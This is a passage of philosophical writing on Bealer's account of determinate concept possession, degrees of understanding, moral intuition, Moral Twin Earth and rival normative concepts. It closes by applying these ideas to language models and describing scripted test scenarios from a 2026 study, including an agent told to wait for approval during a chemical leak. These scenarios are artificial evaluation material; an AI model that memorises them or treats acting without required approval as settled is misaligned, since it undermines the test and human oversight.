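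Bealer could reply that philosophers can ask a different question about closure, which is whether good reasons for p, and for thinking that p implies q, always provide a good reason for q. The answer does not depend on how long anyone lives. He could also add conditions to the description of the ideal agent, such as enough time and no interference, until what remains is a necessary truth. And Shaffer himself finds it somewhat plausible that we could know contingent claims about ideal agents a priori, since it is unclear how anyone could test them by observation. If so, his examples refute the argument he attributes to Bealer but not the claim that philosophers could answer most of their questions without science.

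Shaffer's point is more damaging to the step from ideal thinkers to actual ones. Someone who relies on her intuition about the driver needs some reason to believe that an ideal version of herself, with a much better mind, would still have it. Whether that is true depends on contingent facts about her, such as how tired, biased or well trained she is. Even if philosophy is autonomous, she may need observation to find out how far she can trust her philosophical intuitions.

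### Whether any counterexample could succeed

Bealer says that his analysis is evidently free of counterexamples. A note in his 1999 paper discusses a difficult case, in which it seems to the woman who coined "multigon" that a triangle could not be a multigon, but when she sees a triangle, she believes that it is one. Bealer says that her cognitive conditions are clearly abnormal. He suggests that a reader who still disagrees with the analysis may be thinking of someone whose possession of the concept is less than completely determinate.

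With these replies and his answer to Kim and Orlando, Bealer can explain away almost any description of a thinker who makes mistakes or has no answer. But a critic could still succeed by finding a natural way of understanding concepts that has all the properties in the definition and still falls short of full understanding, as Sosa tried to do with Mary. A critic could also prove that no possible thinker could settle some question about a concept that people plainly understand. Bealer would then deny that they understand it, but his denial might be harder to believe than the claim that his definition is wrong.

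The claim that people approximate ideal conditions for elementary questions is easier to test, because it is about actual people. If their verdicts on simple cases changed with the order of the questions, and neither rest nor training removed the effect, Bealer could not answer by describing a better thinker. He could say that those questions were not elementary, but then his claim would cover fewer of the intuitions philosophers use.

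## Degrees of possession and where the threshold lies

Bealer allows that determinate possession might come in degrees, but he defines only the complete case. This protects the definition from some counterexamples, but it also limits the guarantee of truth to people who possess a concept completely. Nominal possession, at the bottom of the scale, does not guarantee truth. For most concepts, most people are presumably somewhere in between, and they don't know how far they are from complete possession.

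Even if fully understanding a concept guarantees reliable judgments about it, people who almost fully understand the concept still need to know how their reliability changes as their understanding falls short.

Bealer's claim that people approximate good cognitive conditions on elementary questions doesn't help here, because good conditions don't correct a misunderstanding. Burge's patient would still believe he had arthritis in his thigh even if he were well rested.

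### How much misunderstanding is too much?

Bealer asks where the threshold lies for background concepts, such as the concept of a triangle in a question about multigons. If understanding one concept determinately required understanding every related concept determinately, and every concept related to those, the result would be a radical holism on which nobody could fully understand anything without fully understanding everything. But someone who is badly confused about triangles cannot fully understand a question about them, so there must be a limit to how poorly someone can understand the background concepts.

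Bealer answers that there is a fact about how much confusion is too much. A thinker who is more confused than that no longer understands the question in the mode that Bealer's definition picks out. Bealer thinks that nobody knows a principled way to specify this threshold, and that perhaps nobody ever will. But his definition refers to whole modes of understanding, so it relies on the threshold without stating where it is.

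The definition of determinate possession can be correct without helping anyone apply it, but it assumes that there is a line between determinate understanding and everything else. Bealer assumes this because he is a realist about concepts and ways of understanding them. But even if there is always a definite fact about how someone understands a concept, there may be no sharp boundary, just as everyone has a definite height but there is no exact height at which people become tall.

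Bealer allows for vagueness in the concepts he tests. If a shade is on the border between blue and green, a determinate possessor's intuitions should follow what he calls the "contour of vagueness", so the shade should not seem clearly blue to her. He could likewise accept that some people are borderline cases of determinate understanding. This would do little harm to the definition, but there would be no exact threshold to find in those cases.

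Bealer's answer also concerns only how much background confusion is compatible with complete understanding. He asserts that there is a boundary near the top of the scale, but he doesn't locate it or identify any lower ones. He doesn't say how far someone can fall short of complete understanding and still have mostly true intuitions.

### Twenty test cases

One might hope to measure a person's understanding with a test. Suppose a teacher asks three people which of these numbers are prime: 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13, 15, 17, 21, 23, 25, 29, 31, 91, 119 and 221. Each gives 17 right answers, 2 wrong ones and 1 "don't know".

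| | Wrong answers | "Don't know" | After more thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ruth** | 91 and 119 are prime | 221 | Corrects the errors and fills the gap |
| **Omar** | 1 is prime, 2 is not | 0 | Changes nothing |
| **Clara** | 1 is prime, 2 is not | 0 | Corrects the errors and fills the gap |

Ruth knows exactly what a prime number is, but she was working in her head and did not notice that 91 is 7 × 13. With a pencil and a few minutes, she gets everything right.

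Omar thinks a prime is an odd number that no smaller number except 1 divides evenly. This gives the right answer for 4 and for every odd number above 1, so he does well on the test. He hesitates over 0 because he isn't sure whether it is even, which is a gap in his grasp of a different concept. He also counts 1 as prime and 2 as not prime, and more careful arithmetic will not change his mind about either.

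Clara makes the same mistakes, but then she remembers that every whole number above 1 breaks down into primes in only one way. If 1 were prime, 6 would break down into 2 × 3, 1 × 2 × 3, 1 × 1 × 2 × 3 and so on. If 2 were not prime, 8 would not break down into primes at all. She also sees that 0 cannot be prime, since 3 and 5 both divide it. Her lapse was only temporary, like that of Bealer's student who thought −3 was prime.

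The score is therefore compatible with full understanding in Ruth and Clara and with a lasting misunderstanding in Omar. Bealer's definition distinguishes these cases because it depends on where their verdicts would eventually settle. But the teacher learned where those verdicts would settle only by watching what they did after the test.

The score also depends on the choice of questions. If the teacher had asked about 33, 35 and 37 instead of 0, 1 and 2, Omar would have got all twenty right. She could give more weight to central cases, such as 1 and 2, which test whether someone knows what a prime is, than to cases such as 91, which mostly test arithmetic. But to assign the weights, she must already know what belongs to the concept. For primes, she can look this up in a textbook, but philosophers disagree about which cases a theory of knowledge most needs to get right.

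Even a perfect score would not prove that someone has the concept. In an example from Fodor's *Having Concepts*, dogs are the only things that bark, so someone with the concept of a barker but not of a dog can still separate dogs from everything else. A pupil who has memorized a list of primes could get all twenty answers right without knowing what the numbers have in common.

Fodor adds that nobody could recognize every dog, since some died long ago and left no trace. A sorting test therefore has to be limited to good examples in favorable conditions. He argues that if having a concept were a matter of recognizing its instances in this limited way, it would be hard to explain how people combine concepts so easily. Someone who can think about blue things and about night-flying birds can also think about blue night-flying birds. But blue things are easiest to recognize in daylight and night-flying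 birds at night, so being good at recognizing each doesn't make a person good at recognizing the combination.

### Having a concept without mastering it

Omar's answers are all correct for a different concept, that of an odd number that no smaller number except 1 divides. His case therefore also raises the more basic question of what makes him wrong about primes rather than right about these other numbers. Mark Greenberg (2010), in *Thoughts Without Masters*, points out that this problem is general. When someone grasps a concept incorrectly, nothing they know or can do is enough, on its own, to distinguish it from other concepts that fit their mistakes better. The same is true of someone whose grasp merely has gaps.

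Víctor Verdejo treats concept possession as all or nothing: a person either can think about primes or can't. He treats understanding as a separate matter, so a person who can think about primes may only partly understand what a prime is. On this view, Omar possesses the concept and partly misunderstands it. Verdejo's "possession" is close to Bealer's "nominal possession", so the two disagree less than their different terms suggest.

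Verdejo argues against the view, which he finds in Peacocke's earlier work, that only people who fully understand a concept possess it. If it were true, he argues, people would lack ordinary concepts. Many people don't know that sponges are animals, yet even small children seem to have the concept of an animal. He also imagines Sally, who denies that sponges are animals but otherwise talks about animals as biologists do. If she lacked our concept, she would have a private one, "tanimal", which covers every animal except sponges and which she would understand perfectly. By the same reasoning, everyone else's mistakes would give them private concepts too, and people would share very few concepts.

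Another of Verdejo's examples is John Dalton, the founder of modern atomic theory, who believed that atoms could not be divided. Dalton was the leading expert of his time, so someone else's better understanding could not explain how he came to have the concept. But if he lacked it, we could not disagree with him about whether atoms are divisible. In *Understanding and disagreement in belief ascription*, Verdejo concludes that one concept differs from another in its place in thoughts that people can share, not in how well anyone understands it.

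These examples are persuasive against the view that having beliefs requires full understanding. They don't count against Bealer, who says the same about Burge's patient. It is also unclear whether Dalton misunderstood the concept of an atom. Physicists needed experiments to discover that atoms have parts, so Bealer could say that Dalton understood the concept and was wrong about the facts. Verdejo treats the mistake as conceptual. Bealer and Verdejo would have to settle this before they could say how well Dalton understood the concept, and Bealer has no simple test for doing so.

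Peacocke replied to such examples by separating the conditions for possessing a concept from the conditions under which other people can correctly use it to report someone's beliefs. We could then truly say that Burge's patient believes he has arthritis in his thigh, even if he doesn't possess the concept. Verdejo objects that Burge's cases concern what the patient himself thinks, not only how others may describe him. If the patient doesn't think of his disease as arthritis, it is hard to say how he thinks of it. According to Verdejo, Peacocke's later work seems to allow that people can possess concepts they only partly understand.

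If full understanding of a concept isn't necessary for possessing it, some lesser understanding must be enough. Verdejo calls the problem of specifying this lesser understanding the "determination challenge". Suppose that to possess the concept of a sofa, it is enough to know that sofas are for sitting on and have an upholstered seat and back. Armchairs fit this description too, so this knowledge doesn't determine which of the two concepts a person has. We also need to know how many times someone could mistakenly call a chair a "sofa" and still have the concept. *Partial Understanding and Concept Possession* (2014), which Verdejo wrote with Xavier de Donato, presents the underlying problem as a fatal dilemma for anyone who defines concepts by what it takes to possess them. In his later paper, Verdejo leaves open whether it has a solution.

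André Abath suggests that having the concept of arthritis is knowing what arthritis is, and that Burge's patient knows this in part. This makes degrees of understanding easy to accept, since people often know part of an answer, such as three of the five guests at a party. But knowing what arthritis is doesn't divide into equal parts as a guest list does. Abath would still need to say which parts matter most, and how much the patient's false belief that arthritis can occur in the thigh reduces his understanding.

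### Being answerable to a standard

Greenberg's own solution to the problem about Omar doesn't depend on how much Omar knows. He contrasts two views of what makes a thought involve one concept rather than another. On the "achievement view", which he thinks most philosophers take for granted, the thinker must be disposed to do something, such as make certain inferences or sort objects correctly. On the "responsibility view", which he defends, the thinker must be subject to the concept's standard, whether or not he can meet it.

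People are often subject to standards that they can't meet. Anyone who drives on a public road has to obey the traffic laws, even if they lack the skill to do so. Similarly, if Omar uses the word "prime" in a mathematics class and doesn't intend to give it a meaning of his own, he is subject to mathematicians' standard. This is why his answer about 1 is a mistake about primes. It would still be one if he had got only five answers right.

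Greenberg argues that people can even have thoughts involving a concept that nobody has mastered. If so, mathematicians could be thinking about sets, and be right or wrong about them, even if Bealer had to conclude that nobody completely understands what a set is.

Greenberg only sketches what makes people subject to a concept's standard. He mentions membership in a community, explicit commitments and taking part in a shared enterprise such as mathematics. Some minimal ability is probably also necessary. He notes that criminal laws do not apply to infants or dogs, and a parrot that squawks "seven is prime" is presumably not answerable to mathematicians. So the responsibility view still needs a threshold for being subject to a standard, but it can be much lower than a threshold for mastery.

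The view also gives no reason to trust anyone's intuitions. Being subject to the traffic laws doesn't make someone a good driver.

### Fodor's minimal view

Fodor wants to remove knowledge from the account of concept possession altogether. On his view, having the concept of a dog is just being able to think about dogs as such. The words "as such" matter because someone could think about dogs as his grandmother's favorite animals without thinking of them as dogs.

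Fodor argues for this by asking which beliefs or inferences someone would need to have a concept. If they need all of them, hardly anyone shares a concept with anyone else, since almost everyone has some eccentric beliefs about dogs, for example. People could never really disagree, and they would lose their old concepts whenever they changed their minds. If they need only some of them, we must have a principled way to say which. Fodor thinks this would require a distinction between truths that hold because of meaning and all other truths, and he doubts that there is one.

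Bealer doesn't require all of a person's beliefs to be correct, and his definition doesn't list the ones that matter. Fodor complains that nobody knows what could make a truth a truth of meaning, and he could similarly ask Bealer what determines the line between tolerable and intolerable confusion. Bealer could answer that the line falls wherever confusion begins to prevent a thinker from reaching stable, true verdicts. But the line would then depend on the effects of confusion, so nobody could use it to predict those effects.

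Fodor's view avoids a threshold of knowledge, but it doesn't help much with the twenty cases, because we still have to decide whether Omar, or the pupil with the memorized list, can think about primes as such. Verdejo opposes this kind of approach in *Is thinking a matter of knowing?* (2013), arguing that even philosophers who want to fit concepts into a scientific picture of the mind should avoid possession conditions that require no knowledge. It seems odd to say that someone can think about primes as such if he knows nothing about them, not even that they are numbers.

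Bealer could accept any of these views as an explanation of nominal possession, since they all concern what it takes to have thoughts that involve a concept, not how reliable those thoughts will be.

### Could the guarantee come in degrees?

Bealer says that when someone moves from incomplete and incorrect understanding of a concept to full understanding, they have more intuitions and better ones. Filling the gaps in their understanding adds intuitions, and correcting the mistakes improves them. It is natural to hope that smaller improvements in understanding have smaller effects of the same kind, so that the better people understand a concept, the more reliable their intuitions are.

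One way to make this precise is to call one understanding of a concept better than another if it would let a thinker settle correctly, with a priori stability, everything the other would and more, without any additional stable errors. Ruth's understanding of primes is then better than Omar's. But this definition makes it trivial that better understanding leads to more truths in ideal conditions. It also leaves many people unranked. If one pupil is permanently wrong only about whether 1 is prime, and another only about whether 2 is, neither understands primes better.

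Scoring speakers by their percentage of correct judgments would rank everyone, but the ranking would depend on which questions were asked. Suppose one speaker correctly judges all familiar cases but only 20% of unusual ones, while another correctly judges 90% of familiar cases and 60% of unusual ones. The table shows how many of 100 questions each would get right.

| | First speaker | Second speaker |
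|---|---|---|
| **Everyday conversation** (90 familiar cases, 10 unusual) | 92 | 87 |
| **Philosophy seminar** (10 familiar cases, 90 unusual) | 28 | 63 |

The first speaker does better in everyday conversation but much worse in the seminar. Her excellent record with familiar cases would be a poor reason to trust her about unusual ones.

Someone who clearly understands a concept better than before may still get questions wrong that she would once have got right. Suppose a child thinks that any animal that swims is a fish, and so calls whales fish. Then someone tells her that whales breathe air and so are not fish. She has learned something important, but she now denies that a lungfish is a fish.

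Small shortfalls can also add up. Suppose a question involves five concepts, and a person has a 90% chance of handling each one correctly. If her errors are independent and any one of them would make her answer wrong, she has only a 59% chance of getting it right. Philosophical questions often involve several difficult concepts at once, so being nearly right about each of them may not be enough.

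A graded guarantee would be trivial if it measured understanding only by counting correct verdicts, so it would need another measure. Signs of understanding such as self-correction probably correlate with reliability, and teachers could check this in arithmetic, where they know the right answers. But that correlation would be a fact about how people happen to learn, whereas Bealer wants a necessary connection that follows from what understanding is.

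A guarantee limited to certain cases is easier to defend than one that comes in degrees. Omar misunderstands primes, but his mistake doesn't affect odd numbers above 1, so in good conditions he will be right about all of them. Burge's patient can be equally reliable about arthritis in the wrists and fingers. In both examples, we can describe the cases the guarantee covers without listing the ones the person gets right.

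Omar could not use this guarantee, because he doesn't know that he has made a mistake or which numbers it affects. We can work out the safe cases for him because we can compare his definition of a prime with the correct one. Nobody can yet do the same for the concept of knowledge. The cases that philosophers use to test theories of knowledge, such as the driver who mistakes poodles for sheep, are unusual, so a mistake that never shows up in everyday life could easily affect them.

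## Whether ordinary speakers possess moral concepts determinately

Bealer includes goodness in his list of concepts that some thinker could possess determinately. That thinker might have a far better mind than anyone alive, so the claim leaves open whether people who argue about charity or abortion today fully understand what goodness is. The list doesn't mention wrongness or what people ought to do, but it ends with "etc." and Bealer would probably add them.

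Bealer's account of understanding can support a person's moral intuitions only if she possesses the relevant concept determinately, or at least if any error in her grasp of it does not affect the case she is judging. She must also be thinking well enough for the difficulty of the question, and be free of the temporary lapses that Bealer thinks are especially common in ethics. If she cannot show that she meets these conditions, her intuitions may still be evidence under Bealer's theory, but she cannot appeal to her understanding to show that they are reliable.

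### A moral test case

The "multigon" example has a moral version. Suppose that Nora has always used the word "wrong" for theft, cruelty and fraud, and also for broken promises. Every broken promise she has come across left somebody worse off, such as a friend who waited for hours in the rain. Her use of the word so far fits two properties:

- narrow: leaving someone worse off without a good excuse
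- broad: leaving someone worse off or breaking a promise, without a good excuse

Then Nora hears about a man whose brother was emigrating. The man promised to raise a glass to him at midnight on New Year's Eve but couldn't be bothered. The brother never finds out and is no worse off. Breaking the promise has the broad property but not the narrow one. If wrongness is one of these two properties, Nora's reaction could mean several things.

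| How the broken promise seems to Nora | If she fully understands wrongness and thinks well enough | If she does not |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrongness is the broad property | She may be confusing wrongness with disloyalty |
| Not wrong | Wrongness is the narrow property | She may have noticed only the harm that broken promises do |
| Neither | She could settle the question by improving further, unless it is a borderline case | She may have a gap in her understanding that no amount of thought would fill |

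A speaker's moral intuition gains support from her understanding only if she possesses the concept determinately, and we can't tell from her answer whether she does. Bealer could stipulate that the woman with the journal in his example determinately possessed her concept because he invented her, but nobody can stipulate this about an actual speaker.

The moral case also differs because "wrong" is a shared word. If two women had each coined "multigon" in a private journal, and only one of them applied it to triangles, neither would have to be mistaken. But suppose Nora's sister has used "wrong" for all the same things as Nora, and it seems to her that the man did nothing wrong. The sisters will think they disagree. Either at least one of them is mistaken about a concept they share, or they have different concepts and it is puzzling what they are arguing about.

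Philosophers have had similar disputes. W. D. Ross held that having promised to do something is always a moral reason to do it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuitionism in Ethics* uses this principle to test readers' intuitions. Henry Sidgwick and G. E. Moore, who thought that what matters morally is how much good an act produces, rejected some such principles. Philip Stratton-Lake (2016), in *Intuition, Self-Evidence, and Understanding*, doubts that their rejection showed any lack of understanding. Bealer could agree if Sidgwick and Moore were right, or if they were wrong but could have corrected themselves without changing how they understood the concepts.

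### Adequate grasp and adequate understanding

Moral intuitionists hold that people can be justified in believing some moral truths without inferring them from anything else. In *Moral Knowledge*, a chapter of *Ethical Intuitionism* (2005), Michael Huemer treats moral intuitions as intellectual seemings, much as Bealer does. One of his examples is the intuition that it is unjust to punish a person for a crime he did not commit. He doesn't count the belief that the United States should not have invaded Iraq in 2003 as an intuition, because it depends on other beliefs, such as beliefs about how many people the war would kill.

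Huemer's counterpart to determinate possession is an adequate grasp of a property, which he thinks makes a person's intuitions about it reliable. The grasp has to be clear, consistent and determinate. Someone who confused being wrong with being illegal would not grasp wrongness clearly, and someone who thought that one act could be both wrong and entirely permissible would not grasp it consistently. Huemer means less by "determinate" than Bealer does, roughly that the person's idea is not vague.

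These requirements are easier to apply than Bealer's definition, since we can check a person's thinking for contradictions without knowing which of her verdicts are true. But they don't seem to be enough. Omar, who thought that every prime was odd, had a clear, consistent and definite idea, but of a property other than being prime. Nora and her sister could be in the same position, each with a clear idea of what she takes wrongness to be. Huemer must therefore also require that a person grasp wrongness itself and not some similar property, which is the hard thing to establish.

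Huemer thinks people can trust their moral intuitions without first establishing that they possess moral concepts determinately. Under his principle of Phenomenal Conservatism, people may reasonably trust appearances unless they have grounds for doubt. So Nora has some justification for her verdict once it seems true to her, and so does her sister for the opposite verdict. Huemer accepts this consequence when discussing a critic's example in which Thelma finds it wrong to eat meat and Louise does not. He adds that some intuitions deserve more trust than others because they are stronger, simpler or more widely shared. For instance, he says that everyone would divert a runaway trolley from five people onto an empty track that ends in a pile of sand. People are less certain about diverting it onto a track where it will kill one person. The sand case is a good candidate for the kind of elementary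 question Bealer expects ordinary people to answer well, though it is so easy that people with quite different ideas of wrongness would give the same answer.

Robert Audi applies his condition to whole propositions. He holds that an adequate understanding of a self-evident proposition *justifies* a person in believing it, and that if she believes it on that basis, she knows it. To understand it adequately, she may have to reflect on particular cases and be able to draw certain inferences from it. A critic can do all this and still withhold belief. Earlier intuitionists, as Stratton-Lake explains, thought that self-evident moral truths compel assent from anyone who properly understands them, which was awkward because many moral philosophers seem to understand the supposed truths and reject them.

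Stratton-Lake objects that understanding is a strange thing to base a belief on. If someone were asked why she believed that pleasure is better than agony, "because I understand it" would be a surprising answer. He argues that a justification has to be suitably linked to the truth. Understanding might provide that link for a proposition like "all squares are four-sided", because its meaning makes it true. But basic moral truths are not true just because of their meaning, and understanding such a proposition is no evidence that it is true. He prefers to say that moral intuitions, which he takes to be seemings, justify moral beliefs.

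This objection does not apply directly to Bealer, who treats intuitions themselves as the evidence and uses understanding only to explain why they are tied to the truth. But it makes his explanation harder to accept in ethics. If the meaning of "wrong" does not settle whether a harmless broken promise is wrong, it is unclear why understanding the word should lead anyone to the answer. Bealer would reply that full understanding goes beyond meaning in this narrow sense, since it also enables people to settle substantive identities in geometry. However, the more questions full understanding enables people to settle, the less obvious it is that ordinary speakers have it.

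One of Stratton-Lake's examples shows how a speaker can detect a false moral intuition. It seems to him that if someone is permitted to do something, it is at least somewhat wrong for others to try to stop them. Huemer lists a similar principle about rights among his examples of intuitions. But in football, strikers are permitted to score, and defenders do nothing wrong by trying to stop them. Stratton-Lake therefore rejects the principle, although it still seems true to him. He needed no new information about football, so this looks like the kind of self-correction that Bealer takes as a sign of understanding. It is good evidence that Stratton-Lake understands permission fairly well, but another false principle might not have such a familiar counterexample.

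### Are people who deny moral truths conceptually deficient?

Some philosophers think that anyone who understands moral concepts must accept certain moral claims. In *The moral fixed points*, Cuneo and Shafer-Landau (2014) argue that some substantive moral propositions are conceptual truths, including that it is wrong to torture people just because they have inconvenienced you. They hold that any moral code for creatures like us in a world like ours must include such propositions. On their account, the concept of wrongness covers acts of this kind as part of its essence.

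Moral error theorists think that moral judgments attempt to state facts but that there are no such facts, so nothing is really wrong. If the moral fixed points are conceptual truths, error theorists seem to have a defective grasp of moral concepts. Evers and Streumer (2016), in *Are the Moral Fixed Points Conceptual Truths?*, agree that this follows, but argue that error theorists' grasp is not defective.

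One way to defend error theorists is to compare wrongness with witchcraft. A historian can know exactly what a witch is supposed to be and still deny that there have ever been any. She accepts that if there were witches, they would have magical powers. In the same way, an error theorist can accept that if anything were wrong, torturing people for inconveniencing you would be. She denies only that anything is wrong. In a version of error theory that Huemer outlines, her theoretical reason is that moral good and bad would necessarily motivate every rational being, and nothing could do that.

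Huemer thinks it would be irrational to give up the claim that enjoyment is better than excruciating pain in order to accept error theory, because he finds that claim far more obvious than the idea that nothing could motivate people in this way. Even if he is right, a person can understand an obvious truth and still give it up because of a bad argument. Stratton-Lake is certain that error theorists still have moral intuitions that they don't believe. If so, their grasp of wrongness may produce the same seemings as everyone else's.

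Stephen Ingram argued in 2015 that the charge of deficiency backfires on the people who make it. In *Moral Fixed Points and Conceptual Deficiency*, Kyriacou (2017) defended the fixed points against him and suggested that error theorists might have an epistemic vice, a fault in their character as thinkers. Ingram replied that this accusation needs evidence, and he thought it unlikely that enough would be found to vindicate the fixed points. Bealer's distinction gives another reason for doubt, because a vice such as stubbornness is a flaw in someone's cognitive conditions and could explain why she keeps denying a moral truth that she fully understands.

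We can use Bealer's definition to judge who possesses moral concepts determinately only if we already know whether the fixed points are true. His correctness condition applies to every proposition, so if the fixed points are true, an error theorist who would go on denying them however much her mind improved does not fully understand them, and if error theory is true, the same goes for people who would never give them up. His 1999 and 2004 versions differ about someone who would never reach a verdict either way. On the 1999 version, she might still fully understand the fixed points, because full understanding only has to enable her to settle property-identities by reflection, such as "being wrong is being A". On the 2004 version, she would not, provided that the fixed points are necessarily true and the concept of wrongness does not depend on the environment.

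### Moral Twin Earth

The sisters and the error theorists all learned "wrong" from the same community, but in 1992 Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons imagined two communities that never had any contact, one on Earth and one on Moral Twin Earth. People on Moral Twin Earth use "right" and "wrong" much as we do, to decide how to act and to praise or blame one another, but a different property regulates their use of the words. For example, moral judgments on Earth might ultimately respond to the consequences of acts, while those on Moral Twin Earth respond to whether acts conform to certain duties. Horgan and Timmons trace this to a small psychological difference: people on Moral Twin Earth feel guilt more readily than we do and sympathy less readily.

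If "wrong" worked like "water", it would stand for one property on Earth and another on a twin planet. A visitor from that planet who called an act "not wrong" would not be contradicting us, just as people on Putnam's Twin Earth do not contradict us when they say that "water" is XYZ. But Horgan and Timmons think that we and the visitor would plainly be disagreeing about morality. According to *Good on Twin Earth*, they use this apparent disagreement to defend noncognitivism, the view that moral judgments do not state facts. The paper rejects their argument but treats it as a serious challenge to philosophers who think that moral judgments state facts and who do not want to define moral words.

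Freiman's *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth* agrees that the Moral Twin Earth example causes trouble for many theories that identify moral properties with natural ones, and offers an Aristotelian reply, on which "good" always means good as a thing of some kind. A good knife meets the standard for knives, and a morally good person meets the standard for human beings. If the people on Moral Twin Earth are human, the same standard applies on both planets, and people on at least one of them are wrong about it. This explains the disagreement well as long as everyone is human. If the Twin Earthers were another kind of creature with a different standard, we and they could both be right and still want to stop each other from acting.

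People on Earth and Moral Twin Earth could have different concepts even if Bealer is right that "good" is semantically stable. He defines stability by comparing communities whose situations are the same from the inside, and people on the two planets have different feelings and condemn different acts.

Suppose that people on both planets fully understood the proposition that it is wrong to break a harmless promise. If people on one planet could settle with a priori stability that it is true, and people on the other that it is false, then by his correctness condition it would be both true and false. So if the dispute would survive every improvement on both sides, either people on at least one planet do not fully understand the proposition, or people on the two planets are considering different propositions.

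Ordinary ways of checking intuitions would not show whether people on the two planets have the same moral concepts or different ones. Huemer suggests that people can check a moral intuition by asking whether others share it and whether it fits with their other intuitions. People on each planet could do this and find no problem. If their concepts are different, people on both planets could be extremely reliable about their own.

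### Rival concepts of what one ought to do

In *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017), Matti Eklund asks what would follow if there were a concept, ought\*, that had the same normative role as our concept "ought" but stood for a different property. A concept's normative role is whatever distinguishes the way people use it from the way they use ordinary descriptive concepts. Lau's *How to choose normative concepts* gives examples for "ought". People who think they ought to do something are typically motivated to do it, and they blame themselves when they fail.

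It matters that the role is the same. *Choosing Normative Concepts*, a review of the book, gives the example of a Bad Guy whose concepts conflict with ours. If his concepts were only the rules of a horrible game that he loved, we could criticize him for playing it. But if one of them settles what he does and whom he criticizes, just as "ought" does for us, he can criticize us in the same way.

Suppose a nurse has promised a dying patient that she will send the patient's savings to a rich nephew. Nobody else knows about the money, and a local clinic could save five lives with it. Suppose that the nurse ought to keep her promise, that she ought\* to give the money to the clinic, and that she possesses both concepts determinately. She knows what she ought to do and what she ought\* to do, and no further improvement in her mind would change either verdict, but she still has to decide where to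 send the money.

A speaker comparing "ought" with "ought\*" might tell herself that she ought to do what she ought to do, but it is equally true that she ought\* to do what she ought\* to do. If she has a reason to go by "ought", she may also have a reason\* to go by "ought\*". The same goes for any other concept she uses to compare them. In *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts*, Eklund (2026) borrows Tristram McPherson's phrase "alarming symmetry" to describe this.

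Determinate possession makes the symmetry harder to avoid, because neither community is confused about its own concept. Fully understanding each other's concepts would not remove the symmetry either. Bealer's definition concerns which verdicts a thinker could reach and does not require her to feel inclined to act on them. A member of the other community could therefore know everything about what people ought to do and be no more moved by it than by a rule of etiquette.

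Full understanding would settle more if a concept's normative role determined which property it stood for. Ought and ought\* would then stand for the same property, and people who permanently disagreed about the nurse could not all fully understand what they were disagreeing about. But this is a separate claim about reference, and Eklund gives reasons to doubt it. On several leading theories, other things, such as the causes of people's moral judgments, also help determine what moral words stand for. It is also mysterious how the power to motivate people could pick out one property. Even if it did, some community's normative concepts might not match ours one to one, and the nurse could ask which whole system to follow.

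Some moral realists need not worry about this, because they can accept that there are facts about what people ought to do and facts about what they ought\* to do without privileging either. Eklund directs his challenge at "ardent realists", who think that reality itself favors some actions over others. They would have to explain what makes one of the two concepts privileged. If "privileged" means something like "the one we ought to use", the other community can say that its concept is privileged\*. If the word is purely descriptive, calling a concept privileged does not seem to address what the nurse is wondering about.

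McPherson (2018) argues in *Ardent Realism without Referential Normativity* that tying reference to normative role would do nothing to secure ardent realism, and that ardent realists can meet the challenge without it. In his review of the book *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2019), Matthew Bedke suggests that they should look instead at our experience of normativity as having a built-in authority to guide action. This may describe well what it is like to think that one ought to do something. But people in the other community could report the same experience when they think about what they ought\* to do, so ardent realists would still need to show that only one of these experiences is accurate.

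In *How to choose normative concepts*, Lau finds no decisive argument against ardent realism but is pessimistic about it. Lau thinks ardent realists' best hope is to say what the privileged property is. Even then, they would face a further dilemma over the practical question of which concepts to use. Lau also doubts there is any standpoint free of normative concepts from which we could persuade everyone to adopt ours.

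In 2022, Camil Golub tried to answer Eklund with a form of expressivism, the view that moral judgments express attitudes such as approval. He argued that if the other community's concepts do not compete with ours, we can ignore them, and if they do, we can argue on ordinary moral grounds that our claims are true and theirs are false. In his 2026 paper, Eklund replies by asking what would make their claims false. If the way the world is makes them false, realists who are not expressivists can say the same. If the normative role of "ought" makes them false, the earlier doubts about reference apply again. And if calling a claim true is only a way of endorsing it, the other community can call its own claims true just as easily.

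Eklund also considers the possibility that the nurse's remaining question is simply what to do, and that she answers it by making a decision, not by discovering a fact. Full understanding could not then answer it for her. If there is instead a further fact to discover, she needs a concept for thinking about it, and the other community might have a rival to that concept too.

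## Where a language model trained on moral text would fall

A language model is a computer program that developers first train to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of writing, including novels, court rulings, sermons, advice columns and moral philosophy. They then train it to answer questions and carry out instructions. If someone describes the man who promised to raise a glass to his absent brother and didn't bother, the model will usually generate a judgment about whether he did anything wrong, with reasons.

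Bealer's definitions allow four answers about how well a language model trained on moral text grasps wrongness. It might lack the concept, possess it only nominally, understand it incompletely, or possess it determinately. The evidence so far fits nominal possession with serious gaps better than determinate possession, but only if a model can have beliefs or other attitudes.

### Whether a model has attitudes

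Nominal possession requires a natural attitude, such as belief, toward a proposition that contains the concept. The simplest argument that a language model lacks nominal possession is that it has no such attitudes. Its developers trained it to predict text, so when it writes "that was wrong", it may only be producing words that tend to follow words like the user's. A relation defined to hold between a model and any proposition it is likely to print a sentence about looks like one of the artificial relations that Bealer excludes, because a photocopier would stand in the same relation to whatever is on the page it is about to copy.

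The philosopher Patrick Butlin argued in 2021 that a system that only predicts text cannot represent the things the text is about, because all its tasks are linguistic. He was more hopeful about chatbots, which may have tasks that concern the outside world. Many models now do such tasks. If one reads a weather forecast and moves its user's garden party indoors because the user wants the guests to stay dry, it has states that do some of what belief and desire do in the umbrella example. Bealer doubts that belief is just a state with such a role, but he says nearly all of his account is compatible with the view that it is. His theory therefore doesn't exclude models from the start.

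Another argument appeals to motivation. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that current models lack moral competence if such competence requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others. But a person who doesn't care about morality can still believe that an act is wrong, so a model's lack of concern would not show that it lacks the concept.

Rewording provides a better test. A belief is an attitude toward a proposition, not toward a particular sentence, so someone's verdict on a case should not depend on how the case is phrased. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tried this with nine models. They put each model in three scripted jobs in which it could either act or hold back, and in which both choices were defensible:

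- An agent that monitors a factory detects a chemical leak. An engineer wants it to intervene, but its instructions say to wait for approval.
- A support agent can recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who has already refused one because of the cost.
- An agent for a financial company can answer a question about the company's use of data or just send a link to the privacy policy.

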